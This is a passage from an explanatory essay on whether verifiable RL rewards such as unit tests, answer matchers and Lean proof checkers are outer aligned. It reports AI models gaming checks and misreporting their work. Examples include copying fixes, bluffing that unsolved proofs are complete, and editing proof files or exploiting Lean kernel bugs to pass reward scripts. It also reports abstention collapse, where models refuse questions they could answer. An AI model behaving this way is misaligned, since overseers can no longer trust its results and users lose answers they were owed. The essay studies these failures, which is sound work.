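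Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested what happens in practice. One of their measures, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), captures how much the working affects the answer. They cut the working off after k tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability p_k of the answer it had eventually given. If the full working has T tokens, then

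CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, each distribution covers whether or not the model gives that answer. If cutting the working short never changes the probability of that answer, every term is zero and the working made no difference.

Another metric, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether an outsider can follow the working. The researchers deleted the answer from the working and gave the rest to a different model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if that model reached the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Working that passes this test can still lack some steps.

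Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and maths tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On the tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without working did about as well as one trained with working. On the others, training with working led to average accuracy about 18 points higher.

CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. This fits the indirect argument fairly well, since those may be the tasks where the model most needed its working. But the experiments used small models and many unusual puzzles, such as rotating a grid of numbers, so the proportions may differ for large models on hard mathematics.

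A model's reasoning can also be sound but hard to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, because its rewards covered only the answer and the format. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

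### Turning omissions into checks

An optimist can point to DeepSeek's language reward as a model for fixing the other omissions. Whenever a checker leaves something out, developers can add another check. Programs can cover part of most of the requirements discussed so far:

| Requirement | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainable code | Whether it builds and follows fixed style rules | Whether the design suits the project |
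| Limited scope | Which files changed, and by how many lines | Whether each edit was necessary |
| Security | Whether particular attacks succeed | Who should have access to which data |
| Readable working | How many words are in the right language | Whether the explanation is clear |

Lu and colleagues divide the work similarly, using programs to check style rules and file limits and a language model to judge code quality. They also automatically check that any new tests an agent writes fail on the original code, since tests that pass while the bug is still there can't have detected it.

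These checks can also have loopholes. Wu and colleagues found that some existing security tests inspected the text of the code, so a solution could sometimes pass by including certain comments. They rewrote the tests to launch real attacks against the running program.

Developers also have to combine the extra checks with tests that the code works. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) points out that empty code would always count as safe. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving code quality, describes a case where rewarding quality alone led a model to write empty code or only comments.

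For requirements that need judgement, developers can add a language model as a judge. That part of the reward is then a learned approximation of human judgement, which verifiable rewards were supposed to replace. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. GPT-5.4 mini revised its code over five rounds, using feedback from a language model that read the code and judged its security. The share of programs that the judge rated secure rose by 16 percentage points, but hidden tests of function and security showed no improvement.

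The paper's own system, FALCON, attacks the program and examines a record of what happened. It raised the score on the hidden tests from 61% to 87%. When the record is unclear, FALCON has a language model judge it, which is easier than judging source code. GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time on records of behaviour and 61% of the time on source code.

When Le and colleagues used FALCON as a training reward, they removed the language model and relied on crashes and 21 programmed detectors. Code counted as secure unless it crashed or triggered a detector. This keeps the reward verifiable, but it does not penalize vulnerabilities that no detector covers.

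A judge can have a large effect on training even if its scores barely vary. Suppose all eight solutions in a group pass the tests, and the reward is the judge's score for quality. It gives one solution 0.9 and the other seven 0.8. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation, which is only 0.033 here, so the higher-scored solution gets an advantage of +2.65. A single correct solution in a group with seven failures gets the same advantage. If the judge was wrong to score that solution higher, GRPO reinforces the mistake just as strongly. As the policy gets better at passing the tests, more groups contain only passing solutions, and in those groups the judge's scores alone determine what the policy learns.

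These checks all examine the final code, so none would catch the copied median patch. To catch it, developers have to inspect the record of the attempt. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's benchmark gives zero to attempts in which the model unfairly consulted sources containing the solution. The Qwen team monitored its agents' actions during training for similar reasons. A reward based on such a record depends on all of τ, so it can be different for copying and debugging. But a person or model still has to decide when looking something up counts as cheating.

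### Leaving conduct to other training

Optimists can also argue that a task reward doesn't need to cover conduct, because developers combine checkers with other rewards, as DeepSeek did for R1. Unit tests could teach a model to write working code while other rewards teach it to be careful and honest. If so, only the mixture of rewards as a whole has to be outer aligned.

This division of labour works best when good and bad conduct earn the same task reward. If two approaches pass equally often, even a small extra reward for the better one will favour it. Yu and colleagues found something like this when they added either CIR or SR to the reward for correct answers. The models' written reasoning became clearer and mattered more to their answers, while accuracy stayed about the same.

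Discouraging bad conduct is harder when it passes more often than good conduct. In the example with the median bug, copying passes 95% of the time and debugging 40%. Suppose the developers detect a share d of the copied solutions and give those solutions zero reward. Copying then earns 0.95 × (1 − d) on average, which is less than the 0.40 for debugging only if d is greater than about 58%, so training will still favour copying if the developers catch half of it.

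An additional reward can even make the problem worse. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model trained on the reward

R = S − λC

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. This isn't an outcome reward, because two routes to the same patch can have different costs. Users have good reason to want cheap solutions. But if the cost penalty is 0.10 for debugging the median function and 0.02 for copying the fix, the two routes earn 0.90 and 0.98. The tests alone would have rewarded them equally.

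In these examples, both rewards apply to the same attempts. In practice, developers may use tests to grade coding tasks and reward models to grade conversations. The two rewards then never conflict on the same attempt, and a model can score well on both by being scrupulous in conversation and taking shortcuts in code. This arrangement works only if good conduct learned in conversation carries over to coding tasks and lasts through training that may reward the opposite.

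## Does pass/fail reward teach a model to bluff?

Pass/fail rewards discourage good conduct such as admitting ignorance. Suppose an answer matcher gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing gets more reward whenever p is above zero. Even a blind guess at an AIME answer gets 0.001 on average.

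GRPO can turn this small difference into a strong push toward guessing. If seven of eight attempts say "I don't know" and the eighth is a lucky guess, GRPO reinforces the guess as strongly as any other rare pass and makes the admissions of ignorance less likely. If the guess is wrong, the policy learns nothing from the group, and an admission of ignorance can never get a positive advantage in any group.

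### Signs of bluffing in released models

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this incentive to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text that mentions many facts too rarely for it to learn them. They also argue that later training fails to remove the errors because developers want high scores on benchmarks that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

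Kalai and colleagues are making an argument about incentives, and they didn't train models to test it. If they are right about pretraining, pass/fail rewards help sustain false statements but aren't the only cause of them.

Mathematical proofs are a harder test of whether models admit failure. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each problem. Experienced competitors graded the proofs. The best model earned 30% of the points and seven models earned less than 5%, yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problems. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 admitted it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. Many models also put a final answer in a box when the problem required only a proof, probably because their training had rewarded them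 for matching a reference answer.

The prompt asked for a complete proof and didn't mention the option of giving up, which may have encouraged the false claims. The test also can't separate the effect of pass/fail rewards from that of other training.

Models have since become much better at olympiad proofs, but many still claim to have proved things they haven't. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 olympiad. The same project altered statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 38% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%. Some of these failures may come from a tendency to accept whatever the user says, which training on human preferences could also encourage.

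Telling a model that mistakes will be penalized doesn't seem to reduce bluffing much. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that wrong answers would lose up to 100 points, while right answers earned 1 and "I don't know" earned 0. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its answer is more than 99% likely to be right. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even where more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

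### Penalties for wrong answers

Developers can put the penalty into the training reward instead. If a wrong answer costs c, answering earns

p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is more than 0 only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the prompt, so that a model can know how cautious to be.

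Mohamadi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems with several different penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of problems wrong and almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered the share of right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems, including many it could have solved.

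Larger penalties can make a model stop answering altogether. In the same study, a smaller model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" with a penalty of only 1.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can almost stop answering even when the reward is sensible. A model's willingness to answer is partly shared across questions. If answering loses points on average, training can lower that willingness on all questions, including those the model would get right. Once the model almost never answers, it gets almost no signal that answering would earn reward. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model also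 has little effect at that point.

They demonstrated this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering across 500 easy questions fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model's probability of answering fell just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

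Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose the model abstains in seven attempts and answers in one. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3. When answers are this rare, a penalty of 3 acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 50%.

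Other researchers have adjusted the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward that ranges from +1 if all the model's attempts at the question fail to −1 if they all succeed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives "I don't know" 0.3 on an unanswerable question, or 1 if the model also correctly identifies what is missing. On an answerable question, "I don't know" scores −1 and a wrong answer scores 0. This discourages needless refusals, but it favours guessing on hard answerable questions even more than plain pass/fail grading does.

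### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach makes the model answer every question and state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = Y − (q − Y)²

The squared term, called the Brier score, penalizes confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

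p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the model gets its highest average reward, p², by stating its true chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 by stating 0.6 but only 0.20 by claiming certainty.

A more accurate model still gets a higher reward because p² rises with p. Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Even with that term, deliberate errors can be rewarded if the logarithmic score, another standard measure, replaces the squared error. A model that is right half the time would then get at most 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, so it would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state zero confidence, which scores 0.

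In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the Brier version on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

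| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Average calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model trained with pass/fail rewards had an error of 0.37, the same as a model that always reported full confidence and was right 63% of the time. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The Brier term also helped on the other datasets, but the error there was still large, at 0.21.

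The formula also gives the model little incentive to start improving on very hard questions, because raising p from 0 to 0.1 increases the expected reward by only 0.01. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight. If a right answer counts 2 instead of 1, the same improvement adds 0.11. They also suggest applying the confidence threshold only after training, so that the model never learns to stop answering.

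### Claims that no checker can confirm

Bluffing is harder to prevent when training has to reward some claims without confirming them. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether Python functions were correct. A model that answers "buggy" can give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm it. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so training that relies on tests also rewards the answer "correct" when the tests miss a bug. To imitate this, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded every answer of "correct".

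Suppose answering "correct" earns a reward of b, a valid counterexample earns r, and the model's counterexamples work with probability p. On a buggy function, bluffing (answering "correct" anyway) earns b, and looking for the bug earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore survive training if pr/b is greater than 1. For a coding model whose counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time, r would have to be more than about 1.36 times b.

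Adding c, the penalty for a wrong answer, to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged. A wrong answer then earns 0, "I don't know" earns c, and a right answer earns 1 + c. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p(1 + c) is greater than c, where p is the probability that the answer is right. If the penalty is too high, the model learns to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer correctly.

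Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on a logic task, two coding models and school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the relevant cases. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also avoided collapse because training raised p. On one logic task with pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest. In a control, they rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same initial average reward, and all four runs collapsed.

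The collapsed models on this task could still tell true claims from false ones. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the model's internal activity before training still separated the two well afterward.

Setting the reward for finding bugs very high caused the opposite problem. With pr/b at 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. These experiments used models with fewer than four billion parameters, and many of the measured limits rest on a single run. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would change the threshold.

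### Is the checker at fault?

In the coding experiment, the models learned to bluff from false positives, where false claims were rewarded. An ordinary answer matcher can encourage guessing even if it accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, because "I don't know" gets no reward and a guess might be right. If developers want a model to admit when it is unsure, the policy that earns the most reward is not the one they want, so the reward is not outer aligned even though the checker is accurate.

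Under pass/fail reward, even an optimal model in Hubinger's sense would guess when the prompt leaves out information that the answer depends on, as in the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. It wouldn't need to guess the sum of the primes below 20, because it would know the answer. Real models also face many questions that are answerable but too hard for them.

People sometimes want a model to guess. Someone trying to factor a large number can easily check each suggestion, so a model that is right once in 100 attempts is more useful than one that gives up. Pass/fail rewards suit this kind of use, but they are a poor fit when people have to rely on an answer they can't check, such as a diagnosis. The checker used in training gives the same reward whether or not the user could check the answer.

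A program can compute the penalty or the Brier term from the same answer key, without a learned judge, so a checkable reward can be made to favour honest uncertainty. This works because the model's confidence is about the answer itself. An answer key can't be used to check a statement such as "I ran the tests", which has to be compared with a record of what the model did.

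## Are formal proof checkers outer aligned rewards?

A proof assistant such as Lean comes closer to the optimist's ideal than any other checker. An answer matcher accepts a right answer that came from bad reasoning, and unit tests accept any program that works on the inputs tested. Lean checks every step of a proof, and a proof of a theorem about all whole numbers has to cover every one of them.

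### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which proofs are a kind of program. Leonardo de Moura built it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer programs work as intended, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In many programming languages, every expression has a type, such as number or list, and the compiler rejects code that puts a list where a number belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the expression has the right type.

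Here is a proof that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The assumption `h` is a proof of A ∧ B, so `h.1` is a proof of A and `h.2` is a proof of B. The term `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` pairs them in the opposite order, so it is a proof of B ∧ A. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because it has a proof of A where a proof of B is required.

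The terms for serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so people and models usually write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression", and Lean runs them to build the term. Some tactics are complicated programs and may have bugs. But a small program called the kernel then checks the finished term, so bugs in tactics don't threaten Lean's soundness, according to its reference manual.

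Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography. Anyone can search for a proof by any method, even using an untrustworthy AI model, because a small trusted program checks the result.

### Optimization against a sound kernel

A kernel is sound if it accepts only proofs of statements that follow from the axioms, the basic assumptions of Lean's logic. If the kernel is sound and the axioms are true, it will not accept a proof of any false statement. A policy trained to prove a false statement would therefore get a reward of 0 on every attempt and learn nothing from that statement.

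This guarantee is stronger than a low error rate. Other checkers can pass a larger share of wrong solutions as training changes what the policy writes, but a sound kernel rejects every possible wrong solution, so that share stays at zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, argue that mathematics can be an exception to the alignment problem, which they define as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. They see no gap when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides whether the model has succeeded, because the criterion and the desired outcome are both a valid proof. They add that this doesn't make every reward used in mathematical training perfectly aligned.

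Skalse and colleagues' theorem supports the view that formal proof checkers are outer aligned rewards. If the developers want only a valid formal proof, the checker's reward is equivalent to the true reward, so no policy can exploit a difference between them. The argument also requires that the formal statement be the one the developers want proved, and that the checker's kernel be sound and impossible to bypass.

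### Training with Lean's verdict

AlphaProof, trained by reinforcement learning in Lean, reached the level of an olympiad medallist in 2024. De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, list later systems, including Harmonic's Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level in 2025. Every medal-level system that wrote formal proofs used Lean.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) trains an open prover that writes a whole proof, tries to compile it in Lean, and can use Lean's feedback to correct its mistakes. The reward depends on the output's format and on whether the proof compiles. The developers trained only on statements that the model proved in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts.

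By autumn 2026, AI models were solving famous problems with proofs checked in Lean. In September, OpenAI used 10,000 agents to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, announced three results with proofs checked in Lean and held back another because its check wasn't finished.

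On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, again with a proof in Lean. The hypothesis says that the time needed to decide whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true (the 3-SAT problem) grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had used it for 27 years to argue that other problems are hard.

These results show how much a model can achieve when a program can check its proofs, but not which rewards the companies used to train their models.

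### Does the formal statement mean the same thing?

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, so someone first has to translate the problem into Lean. This translation is called formalization, and small mistakes in it can change the problem completely.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If a formal version leaves out "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model asked to prove it will never succeed, and a model rewarded for disproving it can earn the reward with that one example.

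Leaving out the same condition can also make a hard theorem trivial. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports such an omission in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems. The problem describes a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ, and asks for a proof that n divides the nth term. The Lean version also allows n to be 0. Lean's library treats 0 as having no divisors, so the terms add up to 0, but 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore implies that 0 = 1. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a model can earn the full reward without doing any number theory.

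Subtraction causes other mistakes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Another FormalMath problem includes the claim that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive. This is true in ordinary arithmetic. For example, a = 1 gives 2, and so does b = 1. The claim is false in Lean because 1 − 4 is 0 there, so b = 1 gives 5, and no other value of b gives 2.

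Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a program could certify the fault, for example by finding a counterexample. Half of these were unsound axioms or unproved placeholders in one benchmark, ProverBench. The figures aren't error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and the checks can't determine whether a statement matches the original problem.

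In training, a false statement mostly wastes computing power, since no attempt at it succeeds. A statement that is too weak does more harm because an easy proof earns the full reward. Choosing problems by difficulty can favour weak statements. If a theorem is too hard for the model, a faithful translation has a pass rate of zero, so the developers drop it. But a translation that leaves out the hard part may have a pass rate of 30%, so they keep it.

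The AI system Aristotle solved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that nobody noticed the mistake in the statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof was valid for the statement Aristotle was given, so training on such statements needn't teach a model bad reasoning, but it does reward the model for solving a different problem from the one people had in mind.

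### How often automatic translation fails

Training a prover takes a lot of formal statements, so developers often use language models to translate problems into Lean. The Chinese company Meituan compared several of these models in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report on its own 560-billion-parameter prover. A translation passed if Lean could read it and a language model judged that it meant the same as the original. This table shows how often none of a model's eight attempts passed, on a set of combinatorics problems and on problems from the Putnam, an American university competition:

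| Model | Year | Failed on CombiBench | Failed on PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 2025 | 75% | 41% |
| Goedel-V2-Formalizer-32B | 2025 | 27% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 8% | 7% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, with feedback from tools | 2026 | 3% | 2% |

The failure rates would be higher with only one attempt per problem. The judge can also be wrong, and Meituan used the same kind of judge to select its training data, so some of its model's advantage may come from learning what the judge accepts.

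Judging translations is hard even for strong models. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels, asking it to find six kinds of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

The kernel checks the proof mechanically, but the reward for solving the original problem also depends on a judgement about whether the formal statement means the same thing as that problem. If a language model makes that judgement, this part of the system has the same weakness as a reward model in RLHF.

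Famous results need this kind of judgement too. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the Lean statement that OpenAI had proved. It correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the algorithm's running time than the main theorem in OpenAI's paper. The weaker limit still grows more slowly than any exponential, which is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). AI models compared the Lean proof of Anthropic's refutation with the printed one, according to a passage from Anthropic's paper quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Lean can't make this comparison because the printed proof is in English.

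### Exploits outside the kernel

In training, the reward usually comes from a script that runs Lean and reads the result. A policy can sometimes exploit the script without getting a false proof past Lean's kernel.

Lean users can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. Lean then treats the statement as an axiom and prints a warning. Users can also declare their own axioms, including false ones. If the reward script doesn't check for `sorry` and added axioms, a policy can earn the reward by assuming what it was supposed to prove.

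DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open prover trained with reinforcement learning, produced proofs that avoided the warning. They used a tactic called `apply?`, which in older versions of Lean could leave a gap without reporting an error. A separate error then made Lean drop the theorem before the kernel checked it. Lean reported no problem, so the proofs appeared to pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such proofs among the model's claimed successes. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes this as reward hacking, but the proofs were answers to benchmark problems, so they don't show that the model was rewarded for the trick in training.

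Around step 80 of Meituan's reinforcement learning run, the share of proofs that passed jumped because the model had learned to cheat by adding its own commands and definitions. The team's script checked only that each proof compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, so the model could edit everything else in the file.

The team wrote a stricter check that examines the structure of the whole file, then restarted training from step 80. Here is how two versions of the model did on 1,024 training problems:

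| Requirement | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The proof compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The proof also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

With the old reward, 71% of the proofs that passed the original script failed the stricter check. The repaired reward also led to many more valid proofs, so the loophole had made the model worse at its real task. Both versions started from the same point, which makes the reward the likely cause, though Meituan reports only one run with each reward.

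Lean's developers now have stronger defences. Their guide to validating Lean proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones rather than with honest attempts. For high-risk uses, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the model's proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do. It then exports the finished term, checks it with the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file. Rute (2025) had proposed a similar comparison on the Lean community's forum. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks in training rewards as well as benchmarks.

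Less strict checking methods can still fail badly. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a nonsensical proof. Lean's editor marked it as correct because of a flaw in a function outside the kernel that cuts up strings of text.

### Bugs in the kernel

Comparator can't catch a false proof that the kernel itself accepts. Two bugs that made the kernel accept false proofs became known in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but comparator was not affected, according to the Lean (2026) release notes.

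The other was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The disproof, which Kumar produced with AI assistance, exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the bug could be used to prove any theorem, even with comparator. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

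Training would strongly reinforce exploiting a bug like this, because a proof of a contradiction can be reused to prove every theorem, true or false. In the training experiments on code, the tricks that became dominant were reusable in the same way.

One defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists four and points out that disagreements between them can reveal bugs. However, Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda had a different bug, and the proof exploited both.

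A better defence would be to prove that the kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a kernel written in Lean itself, with proofs that parts of it are correct. This kernel can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. But the project's unfinished parts include the data types involved in the Collatz bug, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*.

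That essay sets out a $256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas. Max is betting that within a year, an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass comparator and mislead experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. Max thinks reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and sees no reason to expect Lean to be an exception. Both worry that a model trained to defeat the kernel and the systems monitoring it could also learn to deceive people.

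Thomas expects models to find more bugs too, but thinks experts would catch a false proof sooner. Experts can export a suspicious proof as plain data and examine it in many ways without running the model's code. For instance, writing out the faulty definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

Thomas's argument is convincing for a famous theorem, because many people will examine the proof. It is less reassuring for training, where a model may write far more proofs than experts can review, and a false one can earn reward before anyone notices. Nobody has shown that a policy found a kernel bug during training, though Max says it is unclear whether all the bugs OpenAI reported came from deliberate searches. After the Collatz case, de Moura wrote, "This is going to keep happening" (reproduced in Openwall, 2026).

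The kernel is still a much better checker than three unit tests, and developers can improve it by fixing bugs and adding independent kernels. But only a sound kernel guarantees that optimization can't produce a false proof. If the kernel has a bug, more optimization makes a policy more likely to find it.

### Proofs about software

Lean can also check proofs about programs. This could remove much of the weakness of unit tests, because a proof covers every possible input. The lookup table for the median task passed three tests, but nobody could prove that it always returns a median, because it returns 2.5 for [5, 6, 7].

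To prove that a program is correct, someone first has to write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that its output be in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no items out of order. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that this useless function meets the specification.

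The specification should also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The empty list then fails, but a function that tries every order until it finds the right one still passes. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. If users care about speed, the specification has to include a speed requirement too.

The median is also easy to specify badly. A natural definition requires at least half of the numbers in the list to be no greater than the result and at least half to be no smaller. For [4, 1, 3, 2], this allows any number from 2 to 3, although the developers wanted 2.5. One of the three unit tests uses this list, so it would catch the mistake.

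Larger programs have many more requirements to write down. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of seL4, a formally verified operating system core whose specification needed extensive revision before it matched what the system was meant to do. A model can help write specifications, but if it also writes the program and is rewarded only when the proof passes, the reward encourages it to write a specification that is easy to satisfy. People therefore need to write the specification themselves or check it carefully. When the specification is much shorter than the program, this is still a big improvement over checking the program itself. Much of what people want from software, such as code that is easy to maintain, is hard to put in a specification.

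### When a correct proof isn't enough

Even a correct proof of the right theorem may not give people what they wanted. The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the real work of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics. If that is the goal, solving a famous problem is only a proxy for it. Thurston gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved with a massive computer calculation. He thought the proof was controversial less because people doubted it than because they wanted a proof they could understand.

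Lean's reward is the same for a proof that explains why a theorem is true as for one that nobody can follow. Lean's logic even treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Developers could add a reward for short proofs, but a short proof can be obscure, and deciding whether a proof explains anything takes judgement.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also shows how much a correct proof can leave out. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result matters in theory because many other results assumed the hypothesis, but it doesn't provide a faster way to solve 3-SAT in practice.

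Sometimes people only need to know whether a statement is true, and then any valid proof will do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe this case, and their claim holds for it. If the kernel is sound and the policy can't tamper with the statement or the software around it, Lean's output is an outer aligned reward for the task "prove this formal statement". The claim doesn't extend to choosing the right statement, helping people understand the proof, or the model's conduct. A proof found with stolen computing power would earn the same reward as any other, so even a perfect proof checker is not outer aligned by Hubinger's 2020 definition.

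## Would a perfect checker leave only generalization to worry about?

The optimist's last claim is that developers with a checker that never makes a mistake, such as a sound proof kernel applied to the right theorem, would only have to worry about how the model's dispositions generalize. This is correct by Byrnes's definitions, since a reward that never goes to the wrong behaviour produces no outer failures. But the claim is reassuring only if generalization is a small problem, or at least a separate one that developers can work on after fixing the reward.

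### Correct rewards and unintended goals

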